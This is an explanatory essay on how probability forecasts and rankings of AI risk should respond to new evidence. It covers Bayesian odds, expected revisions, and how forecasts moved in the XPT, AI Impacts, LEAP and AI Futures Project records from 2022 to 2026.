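# Why forecasts and rankings of AI risk can be slow to reflect new evidence, and how pooling and scoring rules affect this

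## What new evidence should do to a forecast

A probability forecast is a number between 0 and 100% that a person attaches to a claim about the future, such as the claim that AI will kill a tenth or more of humanity before 2100. Nobody has a record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate frequencies, so researchers ask panels of specialists and experienced forecasters for their judgement. They often do this in a forecasting tournament, where many people give probabilities for the same questions and the organisers score the answers for accuracy once the outcomes are known. The organisers can also combine the answers to each question into a pooled forecast, a single probability such as the median. Analysts who have to decide where money or attention should go may then rank dangers such as pandemics, nuclear war and AI by probability or expected harm.

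Each of these figures dates from a particular day, and new evidence keeps arriving. Judging whether a forecast has kept up requires a standard for how much a given piece of evidence should change it, and probability theory provides one.

### Odds and likelihood ratios

The arithmetic is easiest in odds. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, or p/(1 − p). A forecast of 2% means odds of 2 to 98, or about 0.0204.

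Suppose a forecaster learns some evidence E that bears on a hypothesis H. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of H should become P(H) × P(E|H) / P(E), where P(E|H) is the probability of seeing E if H is true. The probability that H is false should become P(not H) × P(E|not H) / P(E). Divide the first expression by the second and P(E) drops out:

odds after = odds before × P(E|H) / P(E|not H)

The fraction at the end is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the event will happen than if it will not.

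Suppose a forecaster puts 2% on an AI catastrophe, then reads about an experimental result she considers ten times as probable in a world heading for the catastrophe as in one that is not. Her likelihood ratio is 10, so she multiplies her odds by 10, from 0.0204 to 0.204. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds (0.204/1.204) converts them back to a probability, so her forecast should rise from 2% to about 17%.

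Strong evidence for a rare event often leaves it improbable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) gives an example with real death rates and nearly the same likelihood ratio. An American picked at random on 1 January 2000 had a 0.87% chance of dying that year. About 57% of the people who died that year were 75 or older, against 5.6% of those who lived, so the likelihood ratio for being that old is a little over 10. Learning that the person was 75 or older therefore raises the chance of death to 8.2%, and the person will still very probably survive the year.

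Forecasters can look up the ratio for death rates but not for an AI experiment, so two careful people may read the same report, put the ratio at 10 and at 1.5, and revise their forecasts by very different amounts without either breaking the rules of probability. Agreeing on the ratio doesn't necessarily bring forecasts closer together either. If a sceptic at 0.1% and a worried colleague at 20% both accept a ratio of 10, the sceptic should move to 1% and the colleague to 71%, which widens the gap between them from about 20 percentage points to about 70.

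That is less surprising in log odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, because logarithms turn the multiplication into addition. The log odds of 2% are −3.89, and adding 2.30, the logarithm of 10, gives −1.59, which is 17% again. The sceptic and the colleague have both moved up by 2.30, so the gap between them in log odds is unchanged.

A change in percentage points is a poor measure of how much a forecaster has learned. *Odds technical explanation*, a page on the forum LessWrong, gives an example in which a probability rises from 1/3 to 4/5. That is a jump of 47 points, but it takes a likelihood ratio of only 8. A rise from 2% to 17% is only 15 points but takes a ratio of 10. Starting from 0.1%, the same ratio of 10 raises the probability by less than one point. Forecasters whose probabilities are near zero can therefore take in strong evidence and seem hardly to have changed their forecasts.

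Independent pieces of evidence add up on the log scale, so a second experiment with a ratio of 10 would move the forecaster from 17% to 67%. A newspaper's account of the first experiment should not change her forecast, because given what she already knows, the account is about equally probable whether her hypothesis is true or false. Ten independent pieces of evidence with a ratio of 1.26 each are together worth a ratio of 10, although any one of them would move a 2% forecast only to 2.5%. A forecaster who ignores each of them as too slight ends at 2% when she should be at 17%. This is one reason to follow the advice of the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, in his essay *Update Yourself Incrementally* (2007), to shift a little with every item instead of waiting for one that settles the matter.

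### Why expected revisions are zero

A forecaster also has opinions about evidence that has not arrived yet, and these constrain what she can reasonably say today.

Suppose a laboratory is to publish the result of a safety test next month. She thinks there is a 30% chance that the result will be bad, in which case she would put catastrophe at 10%, and a 70% chance that it will be good, in which case she would say 1%. Picture 1,000 possible futures. In 300 of them the result is bad, and 30 of those end in catastrophe. In the other 700 the result is good, and 7 of those end in catastrophe. That makes 37 in 1,000, so her forecast today has to be 3.7%:

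0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 1% = 3.7%

Before she sees the result, she has a 30% chance of revising upwards by 6.3 points and a 70% chance of revising downwards by 2.7. Multiplied by its probability, each revision comes to 1.89 points, so the two cancel out and her expected revision is zero. This holds for any evidence and any number of possible results, as long as she expects to revise by Bayes' rule. If she expected her forecast to rise on average, she would already have reason to raise it.

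*Conservation of Expected Evidence* (Yudkowsky, 2007) illustrates the rule with witch trials that broke it. In the trials, which the priest Friedrich Spee described in 1631, a wicked life counted as proof of guilt, and so did a virtuous one, because witches were thought to pretend to be good. A forecaster would make the same mistake if she raised her estimate of AI risk when a system misbehaved in a test, but also raised it when the system behaved well, because it might be hiding something. If she was almost sure beforehand that the system would behave well, good behaviour may lower her estimate only slightly, but it can't raise the estimate if bad behaviour would also have raised it.

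There is also a betting argument, which the philosopher Bas van Fraassen put forward in 1984 for a principle he named Reflection. Roughly, the principle is that a person should treat her later self as an expert. Suppose, using the figures above, that the forecaster insists on 2% today but keeps her expectations about the test. She will then sell for 2 cents a ticket that pays a dollar if the catastrophe happens. She will also pay 2.7 cents for a side bet that returns 9 cents if the test result is bad, which is a fair price given her 30% probability of a bad result. Once the result is out, she buys the ticket back at her new price, which is 10 cents after a bad result and 1 cent after a good one. After a bad result, she has taken in 11 cents and paid out 12.7. After a good one, she has taken in 2 cents and paid out 3.7. Either way she loses 1.7 cents, which matches the gap between her 2% forecast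 and the 3.7% implied by her expectations about the test.

*Distorted Reflection* (Briggs 2009) limits this argument by pointing out that people are not always right to trust their later selves. Suppose you are 90% sure that a magician friend knows how a fair coin landed, and you know that he can talk you into complete certainty whether he knows or not. If you learn that you will soon be certain of heads, you should go only to 95% today, which is the 90% chance that he knows plus half of the remaining 10% for a lucky guess. Briggs concludes that the rule binds someone who is sure of revising correctly on true evidence, and that everybody else should correct for the error they expect to make. A forecaster who expects a publicity campaign to sway her next spring therefore has no reason to adopt next spring's forecast now.

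Revisions that average zero can still mostly go in one direction. In the safety-test example, a fall is more than twice as likely as a rise. The imbalance is greater for questions with a deadline. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening within ten years, and its yearly chance stays constant until it happens. If the first year passes without it, the forecast should fall to about 9%. In nine cases out of ten, the forecast should keep falling every year until the deadline passes. The average revision is still zero because there is a small chance that the event happens and the forecast jumps to 100%.

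*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) describes the reverse case, in which a candidate will win unless he commits a gaffe first, so his chances rise slightly with every week that passes without one. Augenblick and Rabin prove that a single series of very small movements can't show that a forecaster is irrational unless we know more about how the news arrives, so statistical tests have to use many series.

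The rule limits how often a person can expect large moves. Someone whose forecast is 5% today can give at most a 5% chance that it will later be 100%. Someone at 2% can give at most a one-in-five chance that she will be at 10% next year, since the average of her possible future forecasts would then be 2% even if all the others were zero. If she thinks she will more likely than not be at 10% by then, she should be at 5% or higher today.

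### When a number does not move

A forecast may stay at 2% after a startling event because the evidence was weak, because the forecaster had already expected the event, because she underreacted, or because nobody revisited the question.

Weak evidence has a likelihood ratio close to 1. A ratio of 1.2 raises a forecast of 2% to 2.4%, which many people would still report as 2%. Dramatic news can also be weak evidence. Suppose an AI system wins a mathematics prize years before anyone thought possible. Someone who believes that such systems would arrive just as early in a safe world as in a dangerous one has a ratio of 1 and should leave her risk estimate unchanged, however surprised she is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one situation in which surprising evidence does count for more. When a hypothesis predicts two observations equally well, the rarer one supports it more.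 Severe chest pain is better evidence of a heart attack than shortness of breath, because fewer people have it for other reasons.

A forecaster should also revise less when she is unsure the news is true. If she hears a rumour that the safety test went badly and gives it an even chance of being true, she should raise her forecast from 1% to 5.5%, halfway to the 10% she would give if the rumour were confirmed, and wait for confirmation before going higher.

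Expected evidence is different, because it can matter a great deal and still barely change a forecast. Suppose the forecaster is instead 95% sure that the safety test will give a bad result, and her forecast is still 3.7% today and 1% after a good result. A bad result now raises it only to 3.8%, because her forecast already took that result into account. In *Predictable updating about AI risk*, Joe Carlsmith (2023) applies this to people who became much more worried about AI after trying GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. He writes that their alarm made sense if they hadn't expected AI to get so much better so soon, but that people who had expected it should have been worried earlier. The same reasoning can excuse a forecaster who didn't change her forecast, but only if it was already high enough. If she was nearly sure that such a model was coming, and thinks its existence justifies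 a 10% forecast, then she should have been saying close to 10% before it came out, not 2%.

Underreaction means revising by less than the evidence warrants. Suppose the forecaster accepts a likelihood ratio of 10 but goes from 2% to only 5%. She has updated as though the ratio were 2.6 and made about two fifths of the full revision in log odds, though she feels she has responded because her forecast more than doubled. The same underreaction at 0.1% would take her to 0.26%, a change that disappears when forecasts are rounded to whole percentages. Anchoring, which is staying too close to a number already in view, such as one's own earlier forecast, can cause this. Underreaction tends to be detectable because if the rest of the revision comes later, it goes in the same direction, so an onlooker can predict it.

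If a forecaster hasn't revisited a question since the news came out, her forecast is stale and doesn't show how she interprets the news. She might answer 17% immediately if asked. Reminding people to revisit the question would fix stale forecasts, but it would do very little for someone who has already looked and underreacted.

The forecast alone isn't enough to tell these cases apart. An observer also needs to know when the forecaster last considered the question, how probable she had thought the news was, and what she had said she would forecast if it came. Suppose she wrote in March that a bad test result would move her forecast to 10%, and in April, after a bad result, she forecasts 4%. She has revisited the question, and by her own earlier account the evidence was not weak. She has either underreacted or changed her mind about what the test means, and the observer can ask her which.

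Pooling can also hide new evidence after some forecasters have responded to it correctly. In a panel of nine, four members may go from 2% to 17% while the other five stay at 2%. The median is then still 2%, and a ranking based on it doesn't change either. Scoring also matters because it affects whether people return to a question at all. If the organisers can't score a forecast about 2100 until 2100, a member who spends an evening revising it well gets no credit for more than seventy years.

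## How forecasts of AI risk moved from 2022 to 2026

Ideally, a researcher studying whether people revise their forecasts would ask the same people the same question twice and know what they had learned in between. Hardly anyone has done that for AI risk. Organisers change the wording, recruit a new panel, or repeat a question about something close to risk, such as the year in which machines will outperform human workers. Still, several large tournaments and surveys took place between 2022 and 2026, and forecasts moved much more in some than in others.

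### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. Some of its 169 participants were specialists in subjects such as AI, pandemics and nuclear weapons. The others were superforecasters, people selected for high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments.

The tournament had four stages. Participants first forecast alone, then discussed their forecasts in teams of only specialists or only superforecasters. In the third stage, the organisers combined these teams so that specialists and superforecasters had to argue with each other. In the fourth, each team read another team's arguments. Participants could revise their forecasts throughout and could earn a bonus payment for persuasive explanations.

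In XPT, a catastrophe meant the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median specialist gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 6% chance of extinction, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. For AI alone, the median chance of catastrophe was 12% among AI specialists and 2.1% among superforecasters, and the median chance of extinction was 3% and 0.38%. The two groups differed by more percentage points on AI than on any other danger. The AI specialists' median odds were about six times the superforecasters' for AI catastrophe and eight times for AI extinction, so the median superforecaster would have needed evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 8 to reach the specialists' figure for extinction.

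Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group materially changed the other's views over four months of discussion. Even the most active participants seldom changed their minds. The researchers suspect that participants were mostly looking for confirmation of what they already thought.

However, the XPT is a poor test of how people respond to news. ChatGPT came out a month after it ended, and during the tournament participants mainly exchanged arguments. Someone who has worked on AI risk for years will have heard most of the sceptical arguments before, and is right to treat a familiar argument as having a likelihood ratio near 1. But disagreement from a whole group of careful people is also evidence, and hardly anyone seems to have given it much weight.

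The exchange may have been too limited to change many minds anyway. In the comments on the institute's announcement, one participant recalled spending about 90 minutes on a pandemic forecast and often waiting more than a week for a reply, by which time the reasoning behind the forecast was no longer fresh. Another had wanted to set up calls because the subjects were too complicated for a comment thread. A commenter also pointed to the dropout rates of 19% for superforecasters and 51% for specialists. When half of a group leaves, its median can change even if nobody revises a forecast, or stay the same because the people who would have changed it have left.

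### How the 2022 forecasts turned out

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares XPT forecasts with outcomes for the 38 of 172 questions whose outcomes were known by 2025. Four of these questions were about AI achievements. Three were about scores on the standard tests MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions from many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth was about when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The table gives the probability that each group had assigned to the actual outcomes.

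| Question | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Events that a good forecaster gives a 10% chance should happen about one time in ten, so one such surprise is weak evidence of bad forecasting. Four in the same direction look worse, but they aren't separate mistakes, because anyone who underestimated how fast language models would improve was bound to do badly on all of them.

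We can't infer from the table that the specialists simply knew more, because both groups were too optimistic about climate technology and the specialists were further off. The specialists expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but the actual price was $7.50. The specialists' median forecast for carbon dioxide captured directly from the air that year was 0.60 million tonnes, compared with 0.32 million for the superforecasters and an actual figure of 0.01 million. The specialists seem to have expected more change in both AI and climate technology, and to have been closer to the truth on AI, where change came quickly. Across all resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be chance.

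The institute also compared the participants with two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Individual forecasters did not beat either algorithm. Many questions favoured the algorithms because they were about improbable events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. On the AI tests, however, a forecast of no change would have been badly wrong. The median of the participants' forecasts was more accurate than individual forecasts by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that the median beat the no-change algorithm, but it did not beat the trend algorithm.

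Accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with people's estimates of any of the long-run risks, and none of the correlations was statistically significant. So the institute could not use the results to say whose estimate of extinction deserves more trust. The test was indirect, since only a handful of the 38 questions concerned AI and the accuracy scores also covered topics such as hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons. More outcomes will be known in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and specialists 9%.

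All these scores are for forecasts made in 2022. They show how far the participants misjudged the speed of AI progress, but not what they would have said about extinction risk after the Olympiad result.

### Surveys of AI researchers

In 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024, AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences about the speed and risks of AI progress. It published the last survey in 2026. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. AI Impacts asked them, among other things, when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this by 2047, compared with 2060 in the forecast from 738 researchers a year earlier.

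AI Impacts asks researchers how likely it is that the long-run effect of advanced AI will be extremely bad, such as human extinction. The median answer was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023.

Part of this apparent failure to update, which critics of expert forecasts complain about, comes from the question. Respondents have to assume that the machines will exist at some point and judge their effect whenever they arrive. A researcher who moves her expected date from 2060 to 2047, but doesn't think earlier machines would be more dangerous, has no reason to change her answer. If the question had been about a catastrophe before 2100, as in XPT, an earlier date should usually have raised her answer, because more of the danger would fall before the deadline.

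The median is also a coarse measure when most people answer in round numbers. According to its methods *FAQ*, AI Impacts randomly assigned respondents to differently worded questions about extinction, one of which asked only about the next hundred years. In 2023 the medians were all either 5% or 10%. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, so the middle respondent was always close to the border between the two answers. Such a median can stay at 5% while a large minority grows more worried, then jump to 10% when a few more people do. If the surveys' headline figure had been the share of researchers who answered 10% or higher, readers could have seen any gradual change.

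Each survey also drew a new sample, so the results can't show how many individuals changed their forecasts. Some criticism of the project concerns who runs the surveys and who responds. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* connects the project with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and has come to see AI as a threat to humanity's survival. If worried researchers were more willing to respond, the 5% figure would be too high. But that would not explain why it stayed the same for seven years, unless the bias happened to shrink as concern grew.

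Answers in the 2023 survey also depended on wording. When Grace and colleagues asked about the automation of all occupations, the date for an even chance was 2116, which was 69 years later than when they asked about machines that can do all tasks, though the two questions describe nearly the same world. Both dates had moved earlier since 2022, the one for occupations by 48 years, so the direction of the change is fairly certain even though the dates themselves are not.

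Even after moving so far, the researchers' forecasts were still too slow on at least one subject. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Benjamin Todd, 2026) notes that the median estimate in the December 2024 survey was that AI would not solve a great unsolved mathematical problem until about 2054. Such problems include the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar reward. OpenAI announced a solution to one of them in September 2026. Mathematicians may need years to check it fully, but Todd adds that by October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems.

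### Asking the same panel again

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, people from industry and superforecasters about once a month. A sample of the general public answers the same questions. In its eighth wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, LEAP repeated a question for the first time, one it had asked in the first wave nine months earlier. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the results for the 264 experts and superforecasters who took part both times.

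Panellists forecast how much AI will have affected society by 2040, using a ten-level scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Level 9 is comparable to agriculture, and level 10 to the rise of humans. Panellists divided 100% among the levels, and the expected level is the average of the levels weighted by these probabilities. The average expected level rose by 0.39 among superforecasters, from 7.50 to 7.89, and by 0.20 among experts, from 7.86 to 8.06. The public's moved by only 0.07.

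These changes are larger than they look on a scale of ten. To raise her expected level by 0.20, a panellist has to move 20 percentage points of probability from electricity to agriculture, which is a considerable change of mind about the next 14 years. Superforecasters most often picked 7 as the most likely level in the first wave and 8 in the eighth.

The institute also reports that 74% of the participants stayed within one point of their earlier forecast. Moving all of one's probability up a level changes the forecast by one point, so people can revise a lot and still count among the 74%, and the figure isn't good evidence that three quarters of them ignored the news. Another 15% went up by more than a point and 11% went down by more than a point, although everyone had lived through the same nine months. Some of those large changes are probably noise, since a person who answers such a question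 again won't reproduce her old answer exactly even if she has learned nothing. The group averages are more reliable, and the gap between experts and superforecasters narrowed from 0.36 to 0.17, mostly because superforecasters moved more. In XPT, the specialists' arguments had not brought the two groups closer.

The panel was revising its view of AI's impact, but its forecasts of AI capabilities kept turning out too low. In the fourth wave, from 20 November to 20 December 2025, panellists forecast the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert forecast was 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader commented that the score came from a set of 15 problems,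 of which GPT-5.2 had solved five. The best earlier models had each solved only one, but together they had solved three different ones. That made progress look less sudden, but the median forecast for 2030 was still out of date within weeks.

Much the same happened with a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR estimates the length of the software tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. In the eighth wave, panellists forecast the length of the longest tasks that a model would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. The record when the survey opened was 1.5 hours, and the median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added a model at 3.1 hours.

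Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, has reviewed his own and other people's forecasts in the same way. He had expected AI systems to score 32% on FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. They had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue to be $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it was already $100 billion in July. Todd thinks superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and experts did somewhat better. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Things they promised within six months took between six and 18 months.

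Todd chose which forecasts to look at, and surprising ones are easier to remember. Some forecasts held up. He and most others expected no large effect on employment or economic growth by now, and none has appeared. He thinks his own revenue forecast of $225 billion by the end of 2026 may be too high.

AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could be sure whether the faster trend would last. He explains his misses by saying that he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one, which is reasonable if the two seem about equally likely. This became less reasonable as evidence for the faster trend grew, and he says he had corrected it by the end of 2025. He also admits that he had thought of a rise from 2% to 4% as a step of two points, when on a test where progress is steady in logarithmic terms it is as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%.

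### Dates that moved in both directions

The eighth wave of LEAP also included a question on when AGI will arrive. It defined AGI as a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and if so, expected it in 2050. The median superforecaster said 2047. LEAP had not repeated this question, so these dates cannot yet show how forecasts changed, but other sources have longer records.

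Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts, combines its users' dates for several versions of AGI. Those dates came many years closer in 2022 and 2023, as language models improved, but some have since moved later. A date can move later without forecasters becoming more sceptical. Suppose someone thinks that AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in any given year, however long it has already taken. Her median date is always between six and seven years away, so it moves one year later with each year that AGI doesn't arrive, even though her view hasn't changed. The combined date can also move because different users answer over time. Readers can't tell from the combined date alone whether it moved for one of these reasons or because forecasters changed their minds.

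The AI Futures Project, a small research group, is easier to follow because the same few people publish their forecast dates and explain every change. In April 2025 the group published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, had a median of 2027 for AGI when the group began writing and 2028 by the time the scenario came out. His colleague Eli Lifland had a median of 2031.

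Over the rest of 2025, the group moved its forecasts to later dates. Lifland moved his to 2033 in July, after the group corrected its model and an experiment suggested that AI tools were slowing programmers down, and then to 2035 in November. In December, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) introduced a new model that put the full automation of programming three to five years later than the old one, largely because the group now expected AI to help less with the research leading up to it.

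The response to the later dates gave forecasters little encouragement to revise in public. In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, Gary Marcus treated the later dates as proof that the scenario was a fantasy, and reported that a senior White House adviser was angry at having been taken in by it.

In 2026 the forecast dates moved earlier again. The table uses two of the group's milestones. An Automated Coder is an AI so good that the leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. A Superhuman AI Researcher is an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers.

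| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Automated Coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | end of 2028 | about 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

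*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* by Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) gives the reasons for the April change. METR had improved its measurements and new models had stayed on the faster trend, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time for task length from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo was also so impressed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 that he reduced the length of task he thought an Automated Coder would need to manage at 80% success from three years to one.

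In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) described their dates in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* as only slightly earlier than before. They had also redefined the dates to assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, without a government slowing it down. Some of the forecasters had already been assuming this without saying so. For any who hadn't, the new definition would make their date earlier even without new evidence about AI.

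The largest revision came in November, after METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's researchers had studied from inside the company how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. They estimated that progress there was about twice as fast as its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast would be unsurprising, and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration was due to AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) translated this into a speed-up of 1.7 times from AI alone. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up of that size by November had been under 4% in even the most aggressive version of their model. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all now think that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown.

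Whether they moved by the right amount depends on how much METR's report is worth as evidence, which people disagree about. The AI commentator Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks that many of those who revised in November were making revisions they should have made months before, though he also worries that some are now going too far. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he points out that Anthropic itself had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, six weeks before METR did. Forecasters who believed Anthropic then had little left to learn from METR, though distrust of a company's account of its own progress was a good reason to wait for outside evidence.

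Those outsiders could show readers little of their evidence, however, because Anthropic removed most of what METR had found most informative. METR also says much of that evidence was open to several interpretations. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that data on how people inside OpenAI and Google use AI support the opposite conclusion. He writes that the length of the real tasks AI completed at OpenAI with 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October than *AI 2027* or METR's trend would predict. He has no comparable data from Anthropic, so both he and METR could be right about the companies they studied.

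Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their dates later by years in 2025 and earlier by years in 2026, and they gave reasons each time. Three moves in a row towards earlier dates might mean that the first two were too small, or that the news kept getting more surprising, but three revisions are too few to tell. Both forecasters follow AI progress for a living, so they should not be taken as typical of the panels.

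### Misjudged speed and unmoved risk

Nearly all of the errors so far are about speed. It does not follow that people who expected slower progress should now give a higher probability of catastrophe, because someone may think that AI is safe at any speed. LEAP's ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, shows how much speed matters to the panel. It asked for the chance of an AI-related catastrophe, defined as in XPT, in two imagined worlds. In the slow one AI is merely a capable assistant to human workers, and in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives these medians for experts:

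| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Someone who agrees with both figures for 2100 should change her risk forecast when news changes how likely she thinks rapid progress is. If she considers only these two scenarios and used to give rapid progress a 20% chance, her overall forecast should have been 3.6% (0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 10%). If the events of 2026 have raised her estimate of that chance to 60%, her forecast should now be 6.8%.

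But her answers to LEAP's two questions would still be 2% and 10%. If LEAP repeats the questions in a later wave and gets the same medians, the panel may have ignored the news, or it may have sharply raised its overall estimate of the risk. To tell which, the institute would also have to ask how likely each world is, or ask for the unconditional risk.

Because of these conditions, the 2026 forecasts also can't be compared directly with XPT's. In 2022, AI specialists in XPT gave a 12% chance of catastrophe by 2100, covering every possible speed of progress. The 10% that experts gave in 2026 was for a world of rapid progress, and it came from different people, so the lower figure doesn't show that specialists have become less worried. According to a commenter on the institute's announcement, about 42% of XPT's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, against 9% of its superforecasters.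 A panel recruited in another way could have given a forecast several points different from XPT's even at the same time.

Estimates of small probabilities also depend heavily on how organisers ask for them. When the institute asked members of the public for the odds of extinction, such as 1 in 1,000, the estimates were about a million times lower than when it asked for percentages. An employee of the institute wrote that he expected the format to affect specialists and superforecasters less, but the tournament hadn't tested this.

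The evidence is therefore much better for forecasts of AI progress than for forecasts of AI risk. Forecasters underestimated progress in 2022, and many did so again in late 2025, when they had earlier misses to learn from. They have also revised their forecasts. The revisions are clear in LEAP's impact question and the conference researchers' dates, and the AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts by years at a time. The only long series on the probability of catastrophe is the 5% from AI Impacts. It has no deadline, and because its respondents are new each time, it can't show that any individual's estimate stayed the same. XPT followed individuals, and hardly any of them changed their estimates, but it ended before most of the surprising evidence arrived.

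## How rankings of risks respond to evidence

Governments, insurers and charities often work from a ranked list of dangers rather than the probabilities themselves. A list is easier to read, but its order can stay the same even when the probabilities change a lot. The order can also change in response to little new evidence.

### What the order leaves out

Suppose an analyst puts the chance of a catastrophe this century at 4% for nuclear war, 2% for AI and 1% for pandemics. The odds are 0.0417 for nuclear war and 0.0204 for AI, so AI would rank first only if evidence multiplied its odds by more than 2.04. A likelihood ratio of 2 would raise the risk from AI to 3.9%, nearly twice the original estimate, but leave it in second place. Reassuring evidence could cut the risk almost in half before AI fell below pandemics. Someone who sees only the ranking can't tell whether the analyst puts the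 risk from AI at 1.1% or 3.9%.

The threshold depends on the neighbouring entries, which may have nothing to do with AI. If the analyst had nuclear war at 2.1%, a ratio of about 1.05 would be enough to put AI first. In the original example, ratios of 2.1 and 10 have the same effect on the list, although the first raises AI to 4.1% and the second to 17%. Once AI is first, worse news about it can't move it higher. AI can also reach first place without any news about AI, for instance if the analyst lowers nuclear war to 1.5% after a disarmament treaty.

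Some evidence affects the estimate of every risk. If the analyst learns that governments handle emergencies much worse than she thought, she might triple her odds on everything. Nuclear war would rise to 11.1%, AI to 5.8% and pandemics to 2.9%. She would then think each risk nearly three times as likely as before, but she would still rank them in the same order.

People also differ in how high they rate risks in general. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that in XPT, the 2022 tournament, participants who gave higher estimates for AI risk also tended to give higher ones for biological risks and nuclear war. Those who were best at predicting other participants' answers gave lower estimates for all the dangers. A commenter on the institute's announcement suggested that personality might explain part of this, because some people start from a stronger belief that the world is dangerous.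 Beliefs that bear on several risks, such as how competent governments are, could have the same effect.

Two groups can rank risks in the same order and still disagree widely about how likely each one is. In figures that other commenters quoted from the tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 0.074% chance of extinction from nuclear war by 2100, and the median nuclear specialist gave 0.55%, about seven and a half times the odds. The gap on AI was about eightfold, with medians of 0.38% for superforecasters and 3% for specialists. Yet both groups ranked AI above nuclear war, at between five and six times the odds.

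Losing the general level of the estimates may help an organisation that has to divide a fixed budget between dangers, particularly if that level mostly reflects temperament, but an organisation deciding how large the budget should be needs it. The correlation in XPT compares different people, so it doesn't show that a person who raises her estimate for AI will also raise her estimate for nuclear war. If the news is only about AI, she has no reason to raise her estimate for nuclear war, and her ranking may change.

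### Ranking a group's medians

The order of a group's medians can be one that most of its members reject. Take a panel of three:

| | AI | Nuclear war |
|---|---|---|
| First member | 2% | 1% |
| Second member | 5% | 4% |
| Third member | 1% | 6% |
| Median | 2% | 4% |

Nuclear war ranks first by median, but two of the three members think AI is the greater danger. This happens because the median for each danger comes from a different member.

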